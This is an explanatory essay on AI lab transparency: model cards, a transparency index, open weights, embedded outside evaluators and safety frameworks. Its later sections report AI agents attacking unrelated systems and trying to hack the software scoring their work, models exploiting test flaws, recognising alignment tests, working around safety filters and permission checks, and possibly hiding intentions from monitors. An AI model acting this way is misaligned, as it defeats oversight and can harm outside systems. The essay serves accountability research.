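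Under the most demanding part, developers would have to report test results separately for groups such as women or older people, and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explained the need for combinations with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in its factories. Separate error rates for women and for Black people could similarly hide a high error rate for Black women.

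The proposal also let companies withhold proprietary training techniques. If they could not describe their training data in full, they could give minimal details, such as how the data was distributed across groups.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing them, had a model card. Half of the cards were no longer than 238 words, which leaves little room for results broken down by group. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, so developers may have a commercial reason to write one.

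### From two pages to two hundred

The leading labs instead made their documents much longer. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the argument that documentation should cover whole systems, because risk also depends on the data that goes into a model and the product built around it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, includes test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately in 60% of them by itself and in 94% in Anthropic's own app, which adds standing instructions. The margins of error are wide, but a card about the model alone would not have shown the difference.

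That card, from September, runs to about 210 pages. The table compares it with the nine sections of the original proposal.

| What the 2018 proposal asked for | What the 2026 card contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date and version, but no size or architecture |
| Intended use | A link to a separate usage policy |
| Relevant groups and conditions | Results with and without the app's instructions, but little on groups of people |
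| Metrics | Kept, often with margins of error |
| Evaluation data | Descriptions of the tests, some of them private |
| Training data | A short passage naming general kinds of source |
| Results by group and combination of groups | Pooled scores |
| Ethical considerations | Greatly expanded, with sections on child safety, mental health, elections and misuse |
| Caveats | Kept, including unflattering results |

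Anthropic still tests for demographic bias with the question-answering benchmark BBQ, but combines the results for age, race, gender, disability and other attributes into a few overall scores. Readers can't tell from these scores whether a model did slightly worse on questions about disability than on the rest.

Anthropic acknowledges that the model's quality varies by language, then reports an average accuracy of 94.0% across 42 languages on one test. That average could hide a poor result in one language, since it would be the same if the model scored 95% in 41 of them and 53% in Yoruba.

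Some of these changes are defensible. Mitchell and colleagues designed their card mainly for models with a narrow task, such as detecting smiles, and said developers could adapt the sections. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose chatbot. But this doesn't explain the pooled scores, because Anthropic could easily break down its existing results by attribute or language.

The more likely explanation is that Anthropic now writes for different readers. The card has 49 pages on alignment and 27 on model welfare (whether the model might have interests that deserve consideration), but less than a page on training data and process. Safety researchers get much more from it than fairness researchers do.

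Anthropic also reports in the card that the model was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that in rare cases it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. So the card is more than advertising. Anthropic still uses it to disclose faults, although the faults it covers in most detail have changed.

*Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative models, proposes a separate document called a "Fairness Card". It would disclose the prompts used in a test, how much answers varied between runs, how often the model refused, and who or what scored the answers. The paper rates ordinary model cards as limited on the last of these.

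Model cards vary considerably in quality between labs and even between models. In May 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) referred readers to an older model's card for known limitations. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, adding in the change log that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. A dated correction like this is useful because it lets outsiders see what the lab had first left unclear.

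### A model released before its card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card. At the Seoul summit the previous year, it had promised to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly and to disclose whether outside bodies had helped test them. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published a card a week later.

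Google published the six-page model card on 16 April (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, the first version did not mention outside testing. Google added a reference to external testers on 28 April without naming them, and published a longer report in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, calling the delay a breach of trust. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name the outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also told Nolan that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among the testers. The lawmakers had complained that Google would not confirm this, so they got one of the facts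 they wanted about five months after the release.

Google may not have broken the letter of its promise, since a pledge to report publicly doesn't necessarily set a date. It had also called the model a "preview". In the belated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google planned a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 models became "generally available". Under that definition, a company can give the public a model for months before the main report is due.

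Other labs narrowed the promise in similar ways. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and published its card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing the product. Fair trade had similar exceptions, where the certifier kept the label but changed who counted as a fair-trade farmer. Some exceptions are sensible, because a lab shouldn't have to write 200 pages about every minor update, but it's a problem that the lab decides which updates are minor.

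Google improved its next major card, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which was published in November and states that it includes more essential information than earlier cards. Criticism of the previous card may have contributed, but European disclosure duties had also begun to apply in August. Those duties have also led to some documents that the cards don't replace, such as Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

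### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a group of researchers, mostly at American universities, has tried to measure whether the industry as a whole is becoming more open, which individual cards can't show. They score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each that a company satisfies. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators about how a company makes its main model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects.

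The indicators measure disclosure rather than good behaviour. A company that publishes its carbon emissions earns the point, however high they are. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. They then settle their differences and let the company respond, which raised the 2025 scores by almost ten points on average.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
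|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports prepared by the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Seven company reports, and six prepared by the researchers |

The rise in 2024 shows how much companies could disclose when asked. Those that took part made new information public on about 17 indicators each. Some of these disclosures were simple, such as confirming that a company had not hired people to create training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% the next year.

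Then the average fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, which was published that December and is still the latest. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition.

The drop from 58 to 40 is a poor measure of how much openness declined, because the researchers also changed most of the indicators. Fifty-five were new in 2025 and only nine stayed the same. The rest were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and several became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

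The set of companies also changed. The 2025 edition included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and they scored 26, 32, 14 and 14 respectively. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. This estimate doesn't adjust for the harder questions.

Despite these problems, the companies' rankings are easier to compare across years than their scores, because all companies faced the same indicators within each year. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. A stricter test could lower everyone's score without reversing the order, although the new questions may happen to cover subjects on which those two companies were weak.

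Specific omissions are better evidence of a reversal because they don't depend on how the researchers worded the other indicators. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company with one of the highest scores, disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies described the stages of training than before.

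The scores also show that companies are more willing to disclose what their models can do than what risks they pose, as Steinhoff's theory predicts. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only three reported how well their safeguards worked. Good test results help sell a model, while Wan and colleagues point out that reporting its risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

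IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. IBM is a less convincing example for the frontier labs because it sells mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what they are buying, and it estimated the total cost of one of its models at $10 million. A lab that spends far more has more to lose if rivals learn its methods. It may also face copyright claims over its training data, and training data is among the subjects that companies have disclosed least about in every edition.

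The five large American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all landed in the middle of the 2025 Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, publishing a ranking can get companies to disclose the easy things but not much more. The Index did have one success on a sensitive subject, how companies protect their models from theft. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about this, but eight of the 13 in the 2025 Index published something, some because the researchers had asked.

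### What an "open" model includes

Some companies claim to be open in a more literal sense, because they let people download their models. "Open source" originally described software whose source code anyone could read, change and share. An AI model has more parts, and a company can release one without the others.

- With the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, study its internal workings and adapt it by training it further.
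- The training code shows how the developer made the model, and can help others repeat the process.
- The training data shows what the model learned from, including copyrighted or private material, and whether it had already seen the questions in a test.
- The licence determines what people may legally do with the rest.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) treats a model's components separately and requires an open licence even for the model card. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data. It doesn't require the data itself, a compromise made because a developer may have no right to share some data, such as medical records.

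Meta's Llama models fell short of that definition even though Meta called them open source. Meta did not release their training data, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use them. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, two language researchers, call this practice "open-washing". In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), they compared more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness and found that many so-called open-source models were open-weight at best. They also saw a legal motive for open-washing, because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements.

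David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker make the broader objection in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that even a fully open model does little to spread power in the industry. A few companies would still own the computing power, the data and the main routes to customers, and could profit from whatever outsiders built on their models. Companies can also use the word "open" to argue for lighter regulation.

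The Index supports part of this criticism. The five developers that released their weights averaged 50 points, compared with about 35 for the eight that did not, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, are more influential and averaged only 30. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model. So a company that releases weights may still be quite secretive about how it made and tested the model and how people use it.

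Still, the weights themselves are very useful to outsiders. Outsiders can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas a lab can change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. They can also examine how the model arrives at an answer and publish what they find without the lab's permission. *Position*, for example, includes a fairness audit of an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A hospital could also run such a model without sending patients' records to a technology company.

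The value of open weights therefore depends on what someone wanted from openness. They make it much easier for outsiders to test a model, but they reveal much less about where its training data came from, and they don't enable a small university to train a rival. For critics who mainly fear misuse, open weights can make things worse, because people with the weights can train the safeguards out of the model and its developer can't take it back.

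### Meta's and OpenAI's open releases

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with a fairly small model, Muse Glimmer. At the same time, Mark Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open-source AI so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones. News reports still use the terms inconsistently. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) called the model "open-weight", while SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) called it "open-source". Zuckerberg's appeal fits the charge that companies use openness to argue for fewer rules, though he may also be right about the competition.

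Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Anyone can download it, but even at half a byte per parameter it takes up more than 400 gigabytes. Meta advertises that it can run on Apple's high-end desktop computers, so a university laboratory could run it, though most individuals probably could not.

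Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Outsiders can now use the weights to test the effects of that training, but not to check how Meta chose its thresholds or what it would have done if the model had exceeded them.

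In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They are less capable than its best models, but their Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and sell them with few restrictions. OpenAI has not released their training data or the weights of its leading models, including GPT-6 Astra.

Both companies released these weights voluntarily and could keep their next models closed, but neither can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. This kind of openness lasts longer than a promise to publish a good system card, which a lab can drop with its next model.

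## Do labs act on what outside evaluators find?

Outsiders can test an open-weight model however they like, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. Anyone can prompt a closed model once it is public, but outsiders need the lab's permission to test it before release or to examine how the lab trained it.

Critics complain that this leaves labs to judge their own safety practice. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who tested its models, and that company policies often discouraged such testing. Its main proposal was a "safe harbor" to protect researchers who test in good faith. Labs have mostly responded instead by inviting testers they choose themselves.

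### From GPT-4 to a playbook

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, test early versions. The testers checked whether the model could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid a shutdown, and found it ineffective at all three. But as OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card, the testers could not fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning might have brought out more of its abilities. They also had no access to the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills.

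The British government began building its own testing team that November, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. By 2025 the labs were giving similar reasons for using outside assessors. That August the Frontier Model Forum (2025) published guidance on "third-party assessments" for its member companies. It said an assessor could confirm a lab's own results, add an independent method, or supply expertise the lab lacked. Labs would use assessors "where appropriate", which left each lab to decide when that was. The Forum also acknowledged that few organisations could do this work and that technical standards were lacking. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gave similar reasons and added that outside tests protect against blind spots.

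OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) goes into much more detail about how to run a test. Most of the advice seems sound, because a poorly designed test can easily mislead. Models now use tools and work through long tasks, so their scores depend on the software around them and on how much computing the tester pays for. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

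A score can also be too high. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. It cut the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the test. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment.

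The playbook has no rule about what a lab should do with a bad result, so a lab could follow all of its advice and still ignore what the testers found. One of its examples is a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that the UK institute found for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked across the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI uses the case to explain why testers need good software, and doesn't mention whether it fixed the weakness. It may well have fixed it and reported the fix elsewhere.

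In September OpenAI added four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. One principle is that the company should get time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Software companies often and reasonably ask for such a delay, because attackers could exploit a weakness that was published before it was fixed, but the delay doesn't oblige a lab to fix the problem.

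### What became of the findings

The best evidence on how labs respond to outside evaluations comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and searched for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded to the findings.

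| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Distinct findings** | 1,120 | About 2.5 per report |
| **Adverse findings** | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| **Findings of significant risk** | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| **Significant risks with a qualifying company response** | 25 | 14.0% of significant risks |
| **Significant risks without one** | 154 | 86.0% of significant risks |

An adverse finding had to come from tests, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a credible safety hazard. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance. They used the labs' own safety frameworks to judge what counted as a hazard, so a lab can hardly object that its critics invented the standard.

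The researchers counted a measure as a response only if it was specific and in proportion to the risk, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. Suppose a university discovers that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison if the user asks in verse, and the company retrains its filter the following week but mentions only "improved safeguards" in its release notes. The researchers would not count this as a response, even though the university got the change it wanted, because nobody outside the company could connect the improvement to the university's report.

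So labs did not necessarily ignore 86% of the serious risks that outsiders found. A company may keep quiet about a fix to avoid helping attackers get around it, or because its lawyers don't want it to admit a fault. It may already have known about the problem. Labs had also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 when the study came out. And outsiders who test a model before release may report some problems only to the lab. Any that the lab fixes before they are published would not be counted, although they could be the cases in which outside testing works best.

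Still, the labs would need to have made many quiet fixes to have a good record. If they silently fixed half of the 154, they acted on 102 of the 179 significant risks, or 57%. To have acted on nine in ten, they would need to have silently fixed 137 of the 154. That is possible, but it would be odd for companies that want credit for working with outside testers, and already publish 200-page system cards, to keep so many fixes quiet.

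The 14% figure could also be too high. A company that announces a new safeguard and credits the testers meets the definition, even if the safeguard doesn't work. To find out whether the figure is too high or too low, someone would have to repeat the original tests, as Raji and Buolamwini did with facial analysis. Their second test could detect an improvement whether or not the company announced it. This method is harder to use on chatbots, because labs change their safeguards often and withdraw old models, but testers could at least try an old attack on a lab's latest model.

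Governments did little more with the findings. The Belfer Center researchers found policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action. Regulators therefore rarely held labs to account for what evaluators found.

This fits the view that labs act reliably only when outsiders can punish them, but the study doesn't show that binding rules would have raised the response rate, because it has no comparison group of labs that faced such rules. Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make labs respond more consistently. In American transport, for instance, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board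 in writing within 90 days, and give reasons for refusing any. Under a similar duty, a lab could still reject a finding, but it would have to explain why in writing.

Casper also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal for company-wide audits, so he favoured stronger outside checks before the study appeared. But it is hard to dispute the more modest part of the study's conclusion, that the public cannot currently tell whether labs act on most of the serious problems outsiders report.

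### A promise of employee-like access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations had not included access to a developer's live internal systems, which made it hard for evaluators to judge how well a lab controlled the models its own staff used.

The Hugging Face incident, named after the model-sharing website, soon made that gap look more dangerous. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the software that was scoring their work. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause a catastrophe.

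In the same essay, Amodei called for slower development and proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the lab trained them. He pledged that Anthropic would do this without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pledge on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same kind of access that day.

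Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can punish the bank. Unless the law gives them more power, embedded evaluators can only publish what they find, complain to the company's board, or leave.

On 18 September, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations called for embedded evaluators to be financially independent, to publish with few restrictions, and to have the same access as a lab's highly privileged staff. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who had led the facial-analysis audits. People from METR and the evaluation nonprofit Transluce also signed in a personal capacity. Both organisations would soon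 negotiate their own terms with the labs, so they had a practical interest in agreeing on a minimum beforehand.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR's team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic said it could not tell the public everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators would see this material and share their evidence and conclusions.

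Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. The Accenture arrangement fits the Forum's conditions less well. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The Forum's signatories also thought an evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab, but the two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's business customers. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it can survive losing one evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit could, but it still has an interest in selling Claude.

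### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's arrangements came two months after Altman's promise. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research would put six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
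- Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, would help monitor and debug training.

The evaluators' own announcements make it possible to compare some of the terms with the Forum's conditions.

| | The Forum's minimum | Published terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | No ownership by a lab, no other significant business with it, and no payment that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve its staff |
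| **Range of views** | Several organisations, free to report disagreements | Four organisations, each with its own subject |
| **Publication** | Methods, findings and evidence, with time-limited redaction for a few purposes, such as protecting trade secrets and security | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| **Protection** | Safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding | None mentioned in Transluce's terms |
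| **Access** | The same systems, data, tools and spaces as senior staff who do comparable work, and candid talks with employees | Selected models, tests and records, with limits on Apollo Research's talks with employees |

The evaluators contradict Altman on the central point. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw reasoning and many records of past training and tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise refers to "scoped rules of access".

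The rule about internal-only models could matter most, because evaluators began working inside labs largely to examine such models. Transluce can study at least one, but it can't tell the public what it finds. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report, so a bad finding could still change what the company does if the committee does its job. But the public could not check whether OpenAI acted and would have to trust the committee.

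Redaction could also be a problem, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, and non-public information includes far more than trade secrets. Transluce keeps editorial control and can reveal whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo's terms are a little more protective, since OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

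### Did OpenAI break its word?

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI's agreements with the evaluators don't meet Altman's commitment and look like a retreat from it. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

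OpenAI could keep its promise to work with outside evaluators while falling short of its promise to give them employee-like access. The first promise is so vague that a short, narrow project satisfies it, much as chemical companies in Responsible Care could claim to have met a vague code. Employee-like access is much more demanding, because outsiders can compare what evaluators get with what employees have.

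Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made that comparison in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

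Some of these limits have a reasonable purpose. Employees can be wrong, and a rule requiring confirmation keeps rumours out of a public report. A company also has good reason to restrict who can read its messages and copy its models, since stolen models could be dangerous. But an employee who wants to report something embarrassing would probably be less frank if OpenAI had to know about the conversation first. Von Arx pointed out that employees also help evaluators notice what they have missed.

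OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation. That is only partly right. No regulator had set any, but the AI Evaluator Forum had already published its minimum conditions and a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the terms of its work. OpenAI also said it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Its assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with them, said they had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

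Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired that autumn, called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise". His firing may have led him to judge the company harshly, but he had also been the technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident, so he knew what such work requires. Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has not yet provided what Altman promised, as its critics say, but it is less clear whether it has abandoned the promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. The pilot will look like a first step if evaluators then get free contact with staff and can publish findings about internal models, but the critics will have been right if OpenAI renews similar terms.

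For now, the episode gives some support to the view that public promises help critics. Altman's promise gave critics a clear standard, and they used it within days of OpenAI's announcement, but it has not yet got them employee-like access. OpenAI did admit four organisations without any legal duty to do so, though the White House Accord and the alarm over OpenAI's own agents could explain that equally well.

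### Access and evidence

Other critics doubt that even full access would be enough. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure evaluators' access to the companies produces useful results. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the approach of Anthropic, the lab that has gone furthest, will create meaningful oversight.

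One reason for doubt is that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few valuable companies, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Labs have sometimes given evaluators very little time to finish their tests. The paper warns that evaluators who work inside labs may come to see their job as helping the developer and lose sight of what the public needs to know. That would resemble the formal co-optation that Selznick saw at the TVA.

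OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although some will be published. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, since researchers who report faults directly to the people training a model may have a better chance of getting them fixed than an academic who publishes a paper. But it is less useful to outsiders as evidence about whether OpenAI is safe.

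Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators have little to verify, because labs' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. No one has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A lab can report good scores on alignment tests, but its training may have taught the model only to do well on those tests.

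Suppose a lab promises to monitor all its internal agents, and an embedded evaluator confirms that the monitor is always on. The evaluator then knows that the lab follows its policy, but not whether the policy works, because a clever model might be able to hide its intentions from the monitor. Better access alone doesn't solve this problem.

Cotra therefore wants evaluators to act more like scientists and produce new evidence. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as they can. Rival labs could then copy methods that work, which they can't easily do in private because of legal and competitive obstacles. Scientists outside the industry could join the argument over safety standards. Readers could also tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one, which is hard if both publish only a verdict. METR's *Our current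 approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studies of this kind, including one on whether a lab's internal agents could get away with serious harm.

METR does not always manage to publish its evidence. Cotra acknowledges that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Publishing such details has drawbacks, since labs have legitimate secrets and a detailed account of how agents evaded a monitor could help someone else evade it. Verification is also useful when a lab makes a specific promise. If a lab says it has stopped a training run, an evaluator with access to its computers can check that without solving the science of alignment.

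### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic shows the value and limits of confidential access. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, and it published the supporting risk report with redactions. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and on 20 October it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had announced METR's employee-like access only five days earlier, so most of the review probably rests on METR's earlier access.

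METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were still limited in what they could do, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

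The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not have reached that judgement without inside access. It criticised Anthropic just as it was gaining more access to the company, which suggests that evaluators who depend on a lab's permission do not always flatter it. In November it published another report, on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models, which caused concern among researchers, according to NPR.

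Readers still can't examine the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's description of them. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk is low, but if that is mostly because the models are limited, the risk could rise with each more capable model, even if Anthropic's safeguards don't get worse.

METR published its review too late for the Belfer Center study, which covers evaluation reports up to August 2026. To meet that study's standard for acting on a finding, Anthropic would have to announce a specific improvement to its monitoring and credit METR for it. METR's team inside the company may also be able to check whether the improvement works. Few of the evaluators behind the 154 unanswered findings could have done that.

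## Do safety frameworks hold when keeping them is costly?

An outside evaluator can warn a lab that its model is dangerous but can't make the lab hold it back. By the time the warning comes, the lab has usually spent a great deal on the model, and a rival may be about to release a better one. Critics therefore asked labs to say in advance what would make them stop.

### How a framework works

The evaluator now called METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by the end of 2025, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

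Most frameworks follow the same four steps. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the steps for biological and chemical weapons are roughly these:

1. OpenAI names a level of ability that would be dangerous. A model reaches the "High" level if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon.
2. It tests new models for that ability, trying to bring out the most that each model can do.
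3. If a model reaches the level, OpenAI must protect it against theft, and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it.
4. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

A higher level, "Critical", covers dangers with no real precedent, such as a model that could help an expert develop a new kind of biological threat. At this level, OpenAI must have safeguards even while it is developing the model. Under the framework, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would write that standard, so it would decide when the halt ended.

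The framework covers only extreme harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not apply to a biased product or a chatbot that encourages one user to kill himself.

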